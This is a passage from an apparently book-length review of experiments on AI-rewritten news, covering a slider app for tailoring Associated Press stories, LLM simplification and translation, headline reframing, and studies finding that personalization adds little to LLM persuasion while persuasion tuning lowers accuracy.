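None of the options the chapter discusses gives the news a political slant, so the chapter doesn't show how many people want one. A workshop study, *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), offers more of a clue. Participants' ideas for using AI repeatedly involved personalization and more control over the content of the news. The researchers turned some of these ideas into fictional products, including NewsLens, an app that modifies articles to suit a reader's political and religious views, and a television that detects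 who is in the room and adjusts its virtual news anchor to their combined tastes.

People give up nothing when they answer surveys or suggest ideas in workshops, and they may be embarrassed to say that they want news that agrees with them. TailorMadeTimes, the research app that rewrites Associated Press stories, gave its users working sliders and recorded how they used them.

### Who downloads an app with sliders

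In December 2024, Chopra and colleagues recruited 5,005 American smartphone users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and told them about the app. A third heard only that the app offered articles written by AI from Associated Press reports. Another third also heard that they could adjust the articles' complexity, mood, entertainment value and political perspective. The rest heard the same as the second group, except that a "facts only" option replaced the political one. Participants' pay didn't depend on downloading the app, which took three to four minutes to install.

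With sliders, 9.6 percent of people downloaded the app and logged in, compared with 6.8 percent without them. That is an increase of about 40 percent, but only one extra download for roughly every 36 people who heard about the sliders.

The political option and the facts-only option attracted almost equal shares of people (9.4 and 9.7 percent). The researchers suggest that some people want slant and others want neutrality, or that people find the two equally attractive. The fourth slider may also have hardly mattered, because both groups heard about the same three others. The people who heard about the sliders also watched a short video demonstrating them, so some of the extra downloads may have come from the video rather than the sliders themselves.

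People who downloaded the app used it for about two minutes on average on the first day, and usage dropped quickly after that. To learn how people choose once they are used to the sliders, the researchers had to pay them to keep reading.

### Ten paid days and ten unpaid ones

Of the 17,854 people who completed the recruitment survey for the main experiment, 3,478 installed the app. The invitation described AI-written news but didn't mention sliders, so a liking for customization can't explain who joined. Participants learned what their version of the app could do only after logging in.

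The researchers randomly assigned 747 people to get sliders that included the political one and 718 to get sliders with the facts-only option instead. The remaining 2,013 were the control group, and each of them got one of the eight versions throughout, without a label.

For ten days, participants earned a dollar for each day on which they read at least three articles, but nothing for moving a slider. People in every group averaged about four minutes a day and used the app on six or seven of the ten days. For the next ten days, the only payment was a two-dollar bonus for leaving notifications on. Surveys at the end of each period measured satisfaction, political attitudes and knowledge of the news.

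The sliders were popular in this setting. With the political slider available, people spent 37 percent of their time on the default regular version and the rest on versions they had to select. The table gives the shares for the paid days, and for daytime reading on the unpaid days in both slider groups.

| Version | Political slider, paid days | Political slider, unpaid days | Facts-only option, unpaid days |
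|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (default) | 37% | 39% | 18% |
| Facts only | Not offered | Not offered | 53% |
| Liberal | 17% | 15% | Not offered |
| Conservative | 8% | 8% | Not offered |
| Entertaining | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| Less complex | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| More positive | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| More negative | 2% | 2% | 3% |

On days when they were paid, people with the facts-only option spent 46 percent of their time on it and 18 percent on the regular version. The shares barely changed when the payments stopped, although people read far less. Users tried several settings at the start and then mostly stayed with one.

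### Readers who choose their own side

People spent a quarter of their time on politically slanted versions. They spent more time on the liberal version than the conservative one, partly because the sample had many more Democrats (43 percent) than Republicans (24 percent). Democrats spent 24 percent of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25 percent of theirs on the conservative one. Almost none of them used the slider to see how the other side would tell a story.

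An average of a quarter could mean that every partisan reads her own side's version now and then, or that about a quarter of partisans read it nearly all the time. Most people settled on one setting, so the second is probably closer to the truth. In that case, the average makes a large departure from the shared baseline by a few readers look like a mild one by everyone.

Those readers may not think of their choice as slanted. Before the experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked people what was wrong with the news. Those who found it too conservative spent about 0.3 standard deviations more of their time on the liberal version, and those who found it too liberal spent 0.10 to 0.15 more on the conservative one. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) To someone who believes the news leans right, a version that leans left looks like a correction. The researchers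 cite earlier studies in which Americans rated statements that suited their politics as more factual than other statements.

People who found the news too complex also spent more time on the simplified version. People who complained that the news was too negative used the positive version slightly more, but this difference could be due to chance.

Non-voters spent 8 percent of their time on the political versions, against 27 percent for voters. They spent 25 percent on the entertaining version and 23 percent on the simplified one, roughly double the voters' 13 and 11 percent. The sample had only 105 non-voters with the political slider, so the exact figures are shaky, but the gaps are large. Rewriting appealed to these readers mainly because it made the news easier or more fun. People like them said in the Reuters Institute survey that they weren't very interested in personalized news, but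 these non-voters used the sliders once they had the app on their phones.

### The pull of "facts only"

The regular version was the most popular choice when the political slider was available, but people may have stayed on it because it was the default. To test this, the researchers designed a second set of sliders with a facts-only option. The regular version was still the default, but its share fell from 37 to 18 percent, and nearly half of all reading time went to the facts-only version, which people had to select. The preference for facts only held for Democrats and Republicans, and for light and heavy news readers. It was strongest among those who had been dissatisfied with the news beforehand.

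Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people prefer neutral reporting. Their draft from two months earlier credited the "vast majority" of users with this preference, which the later version changed to "the majority". The more modest wording is better, since the experiment measured shares of time, not the number of people who prefer each style. The experiment also never gave any reader the facts-only option and the political slider at the same time. People like the facts-only option better than the regular version, and partisans who can't have it spend a quarter of their time on their own side's version, but we don't know what partisans would choose if they had both.

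The app's description of the option must also have encouraged readers to choose it, because it is hard to object to making an article less opinionated "by focusing on facts only".

Some members of the control group received the facts-only version without its label, which partly shows how much the text appeals to readers on its own. On the unpaid days, these readers accounted for 21 percent of the control group's reading time across the six non-political versions, compared with 17 percent under an equal split. Among people who had complained that the news was too opinionated, those who got the unlabelled facts-only version also spent about 0.2 standard deviations more time in the app. So the text itself has some appeal, but probably less than the text and its label together.

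### Readers who had no choice

Hardly anyone who had sliders chose the more negative version. In the control group, people who received that version read almost as much on the unpaid days as people who received the regular one. Reading time was nearly equal across most versions but somewhat lower for the conservative one, perhaps because the sample had fewer conservatives.

Chopra and colleagues call this difference a "customization wedge". They interpret it as evidence that people read things in the moment that they wouldn't choose if asked, which fits earlier experiments in which negative wording made online news more popular. Another possible explanation is that people in the control group couldn't switch versions. They could only respond to news they disliked by reading less of it, and many may not have noticed anything to dislike because they had no other version to compare it with.

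Either way, the result shows a risk of relying on inferred reader profiles. Readers spent about as long on the negative version as on the regular one, so a system that judged versions only by reading time would have had no reason to stop serving it, even though almost no readers wanted it when they could state a preference.

### More satisfaction, but no more reading

After the paid days, the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with the news they had read over the past week, on a five-point scale. They reported the effect of the sliders as a standardized difference,

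$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sliders}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a group's average answer and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation in the control group. Sliders with the facts-only option raised satisfaction by 0.19 and sliders with the political option by 0.09. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, the first effect would move an average reader from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of the control group, and the second would move her to about the 54th. These are small gains, though among people who had been dissatisfied with the news at the start, the facts-only sliders raised satisfaction by 0.23 to 0.34.

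The control group set a low standard for comparison. Slightly more than half of its members (1,035 of 2,013) got the conservative, negative, positive or entertaining version of every story, whether or not it suited them. Those four groups were the least satisfied, scoring roughly 0.2 below people with the political slider. People who got the regular, simplified or facts-only version were about as satisfied as people with sliders, though each of these groups had only about 250 members, so the study could have missed a small difference. A publisher could still reasonably conclude that one plain, neutral article for everybody would deliver most of the benefit.

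Having sliders also led people to rate the app's news as more accurate, trustworthy and high in quality than the control group did, by between 0.07 and 0.20 standard deviations. Yet the sliders only let them choose among the same eight versions that the control group was reading. Part of this gain in trust could be deserved, if people avoided the versions that exaggerate. It could also come from feeling in control, in which case readers would trust a slanted version more because they had picked it.

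People with sliders also found the app more complicated, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They liked the news better, but the draft by Chopra and colleagues finds that, on the unpaid days, they didn't differ detectably from people without sliders in how many days they used the app, how long they spent on it or how many articles they read. They didn't report reading more or less news elsewhere either. Publishers who hope that tailored versions will bring people back to the news get little support from this experiment.

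### No detectable effect on polarization or knowledge

If tailored news divides the public, partisans who can use a slider to slant the news toward their own side are a natural group to test. The study measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other, by asking participants to rate their feelings about each side and make a hypothetical decision about donating money. It measured issue polarization by asking for their views on free trade, police violence, sexual harassment, immigration and gun control, and checking how consistently liberal or conservative each person's answers were.

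The estimated effects on both measures were close to zero for both sets of sliders, with fairly narrow margins of error. This also held when the researchers compared people who had sliders with each control version separately, including the liberal and conservative ones.

Having sliders also made no significant difference to readers' knowledge of the news, which tailoring is supposed to improve. A quiz asked 15 questions about stories that had appeared in the app and paid 20 cents for each correct answer given within 20 seconds, which left little time to look anything up. The control group averaged about eight correct answers.

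Giving people control over the rewriting for a few weeks doesn't make them noticeably more hostile, more extreme or better informed. How far this finding extends depends largely on how much slanted news participants read, which was very little. They read four minutes a day for ten days, about 40 minutes in total, and a typical partisan spent a quarter of that time, about ten minutes, on her own side's version.

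The experiment estimated what happens when people get the slider, and most of them used it for other things. If $s$ is the share of time that people spend on their own side's version, and the effect grows in proportion to that share, then

$$\text{effect of offering the slider} \approx s \times \text{effect of reading only one's own side}$$

If reading only one's own side's version raised affective polarization by 0.2 standard deviations, then with $s$ at a quarter, the sliders would raise it by 0.05. For comparison, the satisfaction effect of 0.09 had a margin of error of about 0.08 either way (based on its p-value of 0.032). The polarization estimates are more precise because the researchers could adjust for how polarized each person was at the start, but an effect of 0.05 would still be easy to miss. The quiz results don't rule out the rival claim either. People spent only about 12 percent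 of their time on the simplified version, so even if it taught them a good deal more, the quiz average would hardly have changed.

The comparison group also makes a slanting effect harder to detect. About 24 percent of the control group received either the liberal or the conservative version for every story, while people with the political slider spent 25 percent of their time on those versions. The main difference was that people with the slider got the slant they agreed with, while the control group got one at random. The separate comparison with each control version avoids this problem but is less precise because it involves much smaller groups.

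Comparing the control group with the people who had the facts-only option is more informative, because the facts-only group couldn't get a political version. They were no less polarized than the control group at the end. On this evidence, neither removing a modest amount of slant from the news for a few weeks reduces polarization, nor does adding some increase it.

### Other media experiments

Chopra and colleagues argue that their results are unsurprising. They pooled randomized experiments, including some on social media, in which researchers changed how much news people consumed or how well it matched their politics. The average effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero, and the effects on factual knowledge were small and not statistically significant. Many of those experiments changed people's news more drastically than a slider does. If changing the sources people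 read has little effect, changing the wording of a single source should have even less.

This makes it less likely that the null results were a fluke, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of years of tailored news. Experiments of this type rarely last more than a few months, and participants keep their friends, their other news sources and political opinions formed over decades. An average near zero can also hide opposing effects, if some interventions polarized people and others depolarized them.

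The app's design would also have limited any harm, because every version covered the same events and drew on one trusted news agency. When a reader asks a chatbot for the conservative view of a story, the chatbot may bring in different events and sources.

The participants differed from typical Americans. Their average age was 38, 88 percent had at least some college education (the national figure is 63 percent), and over 90 percent got their news mainly online. People who trusted AI or had less trust in the news were more likely to install the app. But the outlets participants normally read had almost the same average political slant as those in a nationally representative sample, so they weren't unusually partisan readers. People with settled news habits may be harder to influence than those who would rely on one app for all their news.

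A more basic limitation is that nobody asked the participants what they thought the news meant. The quiz tested whether they had learned what happened, and readers of any version could have done equally well because the versions share their core facts. But readers of the conservative and liberal versions of the DOGE story might have given different answers if asked whether Republicans in Congress were for or against the cuts.

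## When rewriting helps people understand or accept the news

The TailorMadeTimes quiz was a weak test of simplified news because readers spent so little time on it. A more direct test is to give people a rewritten text and question them about it. Researchers have run tests like this to see whether plainer or translated text improves understanding, whether removing partisan language makes people more open to outlets they distrust, and whether tailored information can make a group more accurate.

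### Plainer text

Readers who have to work out a technical term or keep track of a long sentence have less attention left for what the text means. A simplifier reduces that work by splitting sentences and explaining terms.

The largest test comes from Google. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,563 adults, nearly all of them native English speakers. Each participant read short excerpts on a subject they had no training in, and was randomly assigned to see the originals, versions simplified by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. They then answered two five-option multiple-choice questions about each text.

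Readers of the originals got 44.3 percent of the answers right, and readers of the simplified versions got 48.2 percent. Part of each score is luck. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the share $k$ who did know it satisfies

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{5}$$

which gives 30 percent for the originals and 35 percent for the simplified versions. The gain was about the same when readers couldn't look back at the text.

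Medical research papers showed the biggest improvement, 14.6 points, followed by finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) and law (3.5). The aerospace and computing texts were news stories, so 3.8 points is the best guide to simplification's effect on news. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* found a much larger effect with documents such as MRI reports and discharge summaries, where readers answered 82.2 percent of questions correctly with ChatGPT's versions and 62.2 percent with the originals. Simplification seems to help most with texts written for specialists, which most news stories are not. The gain may be larger for people who struggle with ordinary news, such as the non-voters who favored the simplified version in TailorMadeTimes, but Google's sample included few people who read English with difficulty.

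Simplified text also makes people feel that they understand, sometimes more than they do. In Google's study, confidence rose for literature and biology, though the researchers report no clear gain in accuracy in those subjects. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* found that people also felt they understood treatment materials for insomnia and nicotine dependence better, but it didn't test whether they had learned more.

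### Lost qualifications

Simplifying a sentence can make it inaccurate. In Google's study, the question with the largest improvement, 38 points, was about what a lung disease does to the lungs. But the simplified text also describes the disease as "becoming more common", which the original doesn't support. The original calls it "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often.

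The way Google tuned its simplifier made this kind of trade easy. Other Gemini models rated how readable each rewrite was, from 1 to 10, and added penalty points for claims that it lost, invented or distorted. The team then looked for instructions with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average readability} - \frac{\text{average penalty points}}{10}$$

Each invented fact adds four penalty points and each lost nuance adds two, so one extra point of readability outweighs two invented facts or four lost nuances. Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues can't tell whether chance or distortion caused this.

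*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) recommends using a model's simplified version as a first draft, because an expert still needs to check the terminology and the strength of each claim. An editor could likewise catch a missing "allegedly" in a simplified news story, but only if she reads it before the public does.

People who simplify text also lose information, often more than AI does. At NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reporters and language teachers rewrite stories for people with limited Japanese. *Divergent strategies in text simplification* (Hasebe and Lee, 2025) compared 420 of these rewrites with ones that GPT-4 wrote in 2023.

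| | Original | NHK's staff | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability (0.5 is hardest, 6.4 easiest) | 1.31 | 2.93 | 3.69 |
| Sentences per article | 13.0 | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| Length in morphemes (words or parts of words) | 598 | 205 | 332 |

GPT-4 split long sentences and kept more of the content, while the staff cut. Hasebe and Lee checked GPT-4's versions by hand and found that all 420 preserved who, what, when, where, why and how. (It failed to produce a usable version of four other articles.)

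But the staff's cuts had a purpose. In a story about Facebook's measures against fake news, GPT-4 kept the figure that 44 percent of American adults get news there. NHK's staff dropped it and opened by explaining that America had held a presidential election that year. A newcomer may need that explanation more than the percentage. The readability formula counts features like sentence length and word origin, so it can't measure this kind of help, and nobody tested the versions on readers.

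### Translation

Translation clearly helps readers who don't know the language at all, because otherwise they would get no news. It is harder to say what helps people who know some of it. *Migrant Voices, Local News* (2026) combined focus groups of migrants with an analysis of French-language local news. Participants from non-French-speaking countries said they found it hard to get information from local news. Almost 1,000 articles were at an intermediate level, and someone a step above that could understand most of the coverage. A simplified version would help people just below that level, while new arrivals would need a translation. Some participants were also using the news to learn French, which a translation wouldn't help them do.

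People who most need a translation are the least able to check it. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 452 museum visitors, in which those who didn't know both languages often relied too much on flawed machine translations because they couldn't judge the quality and had no alternative. Experiencing the effects of an error could make people reconsider relying on machine translation. But readers rarely notice any effects from a mistranslated news story, so they may go on trusting it. Simplification has a milder version of this problem, since someone who couldn't follow the original can't easily use it to check the simple version.

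### Facts in the other side's language

When a conservative reads a headline about an "attack" on civil rights law, she learns what the columnist thinks happened and which side the columnist is on. Knowing the columnist's side affects how much she believes.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. Suppose she thinks a damaging story about a Republican is as likely to be true as false. She also believes that a liberal outlet would publish it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Once she sees the story there, the chance that it's true is

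$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

If she thought the outlet would publish a false story only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.9. So two readers can treat the same fact very differently without either being closed-minded. She can infer from partisan wording which kind of outlet she is probably reading.

Partisans also tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Rewriting can help if particular words and frames trigger the effect, because a rewriter can remove them, but it won't help if readers project bias onto anything from the other side.

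Rewriting across party lines comes from research on moral reframing by Feinberg, Willer, Voelkel and others. They found that a political argument persuades opponents better when it appeals to the opponents' own moral values. For example, a campaigner might argue for clean rivers by talking to liberals about harm to children and to conservatives about keeping the country's land pure.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether an AI model could make liberal headlines more acceptable to conservatives. They took 20 opinion headlines, each with its one-line description, from the liberal outlet MSNBC and kept the ten that a group of conservatives trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote them. In both of their preregistered experiments, each person saw ten headlines, some original and some rewritten, and never both versions of the same one.

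In the experiment on wording, o3-mini could only swap charged words for milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The swaps had no detectable effect on 176 conservatives. Another group of conservatives, who compared the versions side by side, rated the milder ones as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100), but news readers don't normally see both versions.

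In the experiment on framing, o3-mini could restructure sentences and was instructed to use "a conservative communication style". Trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among the 176 conservatives. It also rose slightly among the 172 liberals, by 0.16 points, so the rewriting didn't alienate the outlet's own audience. The effect was largest among people with little trust in the media.

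Feroz and Kunst also had models play the part of each participant, using that person's demographic profile and attitudes. The table compares real and simulated conservatives, with changes in points on seven-point scales. (The reframing figures for openness come from an analysis that pooled the two.)

| Change in rating | Word swaps, people | Word swaps, simulated | Reframing, people | Reframing, simulated |
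|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

The simulated readers responded strongly to word swaps that real people ignored. Five other OpenAI models also overestimated the effect, and GPT-5, the newest, was often the least accurate. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframing. A publisher that tested its rewrites only on simulated readers would therefore have released a version that had no effect on real people.

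### Whether the reporter still means it

A version that the other side accepts may no longer express what its author meant. The columnist had written that Trump's order was a license to discriminate. The reframed headline only reports that the order is "viewed as permitting discrimination", without identifying who holds that view. She had described the order as the White House making it easier for businesses to discriminate. In the rewrite, the order's purpose is to "simplify hiring regulations", a change that "could permit" discrimination.

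Conservatives who compared the originals with the reframed versions said in 38.1 percent of their judgments that the rewrite had added, removed or changed a factual claim, compared with 24.0 percent for the word swaps. The model had instructions not to do any of these. Feroz and Kunst found that the gain in trust remained after they adjusted for how similar in meaning each pair seemed, but with only ten pairs this is a weak check. The result is also hard to call moral reframing, because much of the change consists of hedging and attribution, with no appeal to conservative values.

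Hedging would be appropriate if the columnist had overstated her case, but Feroz and Kunst didn't check whether the headlines were accurate. They point out that the same method would make people more receptive to false headlines. In the earlier calculation, the reader moves from 0.6 toward 0.9 because the partisan cue is gone, even though the outlet is no more careful than before. Feroz and Kunst also didn't measure beliefs, so a conservative who trusts the headline more may still disagree with it.

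Reframing may do less for a whole article, which gives readers much more to judge. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite a real article about local officials who doubted they could rely on the federal disaster agency. The versions were neutral or highly emotional in tone, and balanced or one-sided. Average trust was between 5.2 and 5.4 out of 7 for every version and 5.4 for the original. But each version had only 45 readers. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, two versions would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the study to detect it, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of Feroz and Kunst's.

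Readers' trust dropped by about a quarter of a point after they learned that a model had altered the article and saw the original. (The paper's abstract describes a small rise, but its results show a drop.) A publisher that discloses that it rewrites articles could lose some of the trust it gained by rewriting them.

Khatiwada and colleagues also tested an article about a travel ban that followed a bombing. One reviewer complained that a rewrite had left out the bomber's nationality. The bomber was Egyptian, and the ban didn't cover Egypt. Without knowing his nationality, a reader has no reason to ask whether the ban would have stopped him.

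### An accurate voice in the group

People also learn the news from each other. If one member of a group passes on accurate information in a form that suits each listener, the others' beliefs may become more accurate. They may then choose to listen to people who share those beliefs.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a statement about a topic such as immigration or inflation, on a five-point scale. They then saw other answers and the reasons for them, and could change their own rating. The control group saw answers from three other participants, while the treatment group saw answers from two participants and a bot. Finally, each person chose three accounts to follow. Participants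 went through these steps three times, with a new statement each time.

The bot ran on GPT-4o mini. Software used each person's demographics and personality to predict which news outlets they preferred and whether credibility, empathy or evidence would appeal to them most. The bot then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets for relevant facts and wrote a message of up to four sentences in the style predicted to appeal to that person.

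People with a bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the control group. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a four-sentence message.

But the researchers had told the bot whether each statement was true, and no group got an accurate bot without the tailoring. Suppose that a person and all her peers start two points from the truth, and that she moves a fraction $w$ of the way toward the average answer she sees. With three such peers she stays put. With two peers and a bot that is always right, the average answer is 1.33 points from the truth, and she moves

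$$w \times (2 - 1.33) = 0.67w$$

If $w$ is three-eighths, she moves a quarter of a point, the difference the experiment found. This calculation treats the bot as one more peer who is right, so the tailoring may have added nothing. People also moved further when the bot cited outlets from different political sides than when it cited only one side, which counts against an effect of tailoring.

The evidence that people went on to follow more accurate peers is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 (perfectly accurate) to 4 (completely wrong), followed peers averaged 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group. To keep the bot out of the average, the researchers dropped the most accurate account that each person followed. This removed the bot for people who followed it, leaving two human peers, but in the control group it removed each person's most accurate human peer and left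 the two less accurate ones.

Suppose people's errors were spread evenly over 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and everybody followed peers at random. The best of three peers would have an average error of 0.8, so the other two would average $(6 - 0.8)/2 = 2.6$. The bot's followers would average 2.0. That gap is wider than the one in the experiment, although nobody in this example looks for accurate peers. The true distortion is probably smaller, because real choices weren't random and some people in the treatment group ignored the bot, but it could explain much of the result.

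A chatbot that covers the news has no list of verified answers to work from. When it is wrong, it could move people away from the truth in the same way, and Proma and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately build a chatbot to do this.

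## Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

The bot that Proma and colleagues tested around the 2024 election had both accurate facts and a profile of each reader, so the profile's contribution can't be isolated. Many claims about personalized persuasion have the same flaw. An LLM can change people's minds without knowing anything about them, so comparing a tailored message with no message can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the model's arguments.

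### The right comparison

Suppose researchers measure support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Let $C$ be the average among people who read something irrelevant, $G$ the average among people who read a generic case for the policy, and $T$ the average among people who read a case written for them personally. Then

$$T - C = (G - C) + (T - G)$$

Here $G - C$ is how persuasive the model is, and $T - G$ is what the personal data adds. To measure $T - G$ fairly, the two messages must differ only in their use of personal data, so both need the same model, length and instructions to persuade. If the generic message is a dull leaflet, any competently written tailored message will appear to show that tailoring works.

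Some researchers add a group that gets a message tailored to somebody else, such as an appeal for a young liberal woman sent to an older conservative man. This group's average is $M$. If $M$ is as high as $T$, matching the message to the reader's profile had no effect, and the tailored text was just better written than the generic one. If $M$ is lower, either the right profile helped or the wrong one annoyed people, and only a comparison with the generic group can show which.

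The size of $T - G$ depends on how differently people respond to the same argument, so knowing more about people helps very little when the same arguments work on nearly everybody. Suppose an argument about cost moves tenants by 10 points and homeowners by 8, an argument about fairness does the reverse, and half the population are tenants. Either argument, sent to everybody, moves opinion by 9 points on average. Perfect tailoring moves it by 10. A system that identifies tenants and homeowners correctly 70 percent of the time moves it by $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$ points.

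### Early studies that disagreed

The first experiments with LLMs had conflicting results. In four studies by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched people's psychological profiles (as described in Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, *LLM-Generated Ads*, 2025). Simchon and colleagues found that political ads matched to personality worked better than untailored ones, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the individual effects as small. Hackenburg and Margetts found little gain from tailoring political messages with GPT-4.

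The most cited result comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Other researchers quote this as 81 percent higher odds, since $0.644 / 0.356 \approx 1.81$. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as evidence of "the decisive role of personalization". But the figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 already had over humans.

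Meguellati's team ran a test with a similar limitation. It compared personality-matched ads written by an LLM with ones written by people, and the 400 participants preferred them about equally (51.1 to 48.9 percent). Both sets of ads were tailored, so the test could not show whether tailoring helped.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale, then the difference between two groups of 300 has a margin of error of

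$$1.96 \times 20 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{300}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

Most studies of that size would fail to detect a real gain of half a point. The few that reached statistical significance by luck would report a gain several times too large.

### Larger experiments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, directly compared tailored and generic messages. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on politics in schools. Each participant in the persuasion groups got either a generic message, one tailored to their traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

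The generic message, the tailored message and the argument had similar effects, of around 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the interview was often the weakest. The researchers had predicted that the generic message would do worst and the interview best because, according to established theories of persuasion, a message works better when it fits the person or gets her to think harder. The experiments could reliably detect differences between the methods of about 1.5 points or more, so they rule out a large gain from tailoring but not a small one.

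People who changed their opinions reliably gained respect for those who already held the new opinion only in the conversations about schools, where the model often argued for tolerance. Persuading people across party lines may therefore do little to reduce affective polarization.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a small gain from tailoring. Its three experiments tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In the main conditions, a model tried to persuade each person of an assigned position in a conversation averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

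The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They put each person's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as age and party. They also trained a reward model, using the same personal data, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about a twentieth. No single method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The table compares the effect of personalization with those of the other factors the researchers varied.

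| What changed | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |

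Post-training, which means adjusting a model after its main training on text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by 27 percent. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. This is a reason for caution about the moral reframing that Feroz and Kunst drew on when they rewrote headlines.

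One possible reason for the small gain is that a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the person types. If she mentions her rent in her first reply, the model can talk about rent. A profile collected beforehand would mostly repeat what she says. This can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring also brought no clear gain in the experiments by Argyle's team when people received a single message and could not reply. The simpler explanation is that the arguments that persuade one person mostly persuade others too, as in the tenants example.

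### More persuasive and less accurate

In the *Levers* experiments, the models persuaded people largely by giving them more information. GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims the models made, and conditions with more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence raised its average from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25.

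But the extra claims were often wrong. Only 62 percent of that model's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

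Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. They put it at 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

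The falsehoods don't seem to be the reason these messages persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model pushed to produce 25 facts for one side of an issue runs out of solid ones and keeps going. Whatever the cause, tuning a system for persuasion alone will probably make it less accurate, even if nobody intends to mislead.

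### Wrong profiles and hidden signals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were mismatched, meaning they suited a person with the opposite traits.

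In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7 percent of the bonus, against 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for mismatched ones. The gain is statistically significant, though it comes to about a quarter of a cent per post. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the new result must come from different readers, the new human writers or chance. (The new writers had instructions to appeal to people like themselves.)

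In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Without the generic group, the study would have reported that a correct profile raised ratings by 0.38 points. Comparison with the generic posts shows that the correct profile made almost no difference and that the gap arose because the wrong profile lowered ratings. If a news app infers profiles from clicks, as in the case of the nurse who reads about vaccine sceptics, wrong guesses could reduce persuasiveness more than correct guesses increase it.

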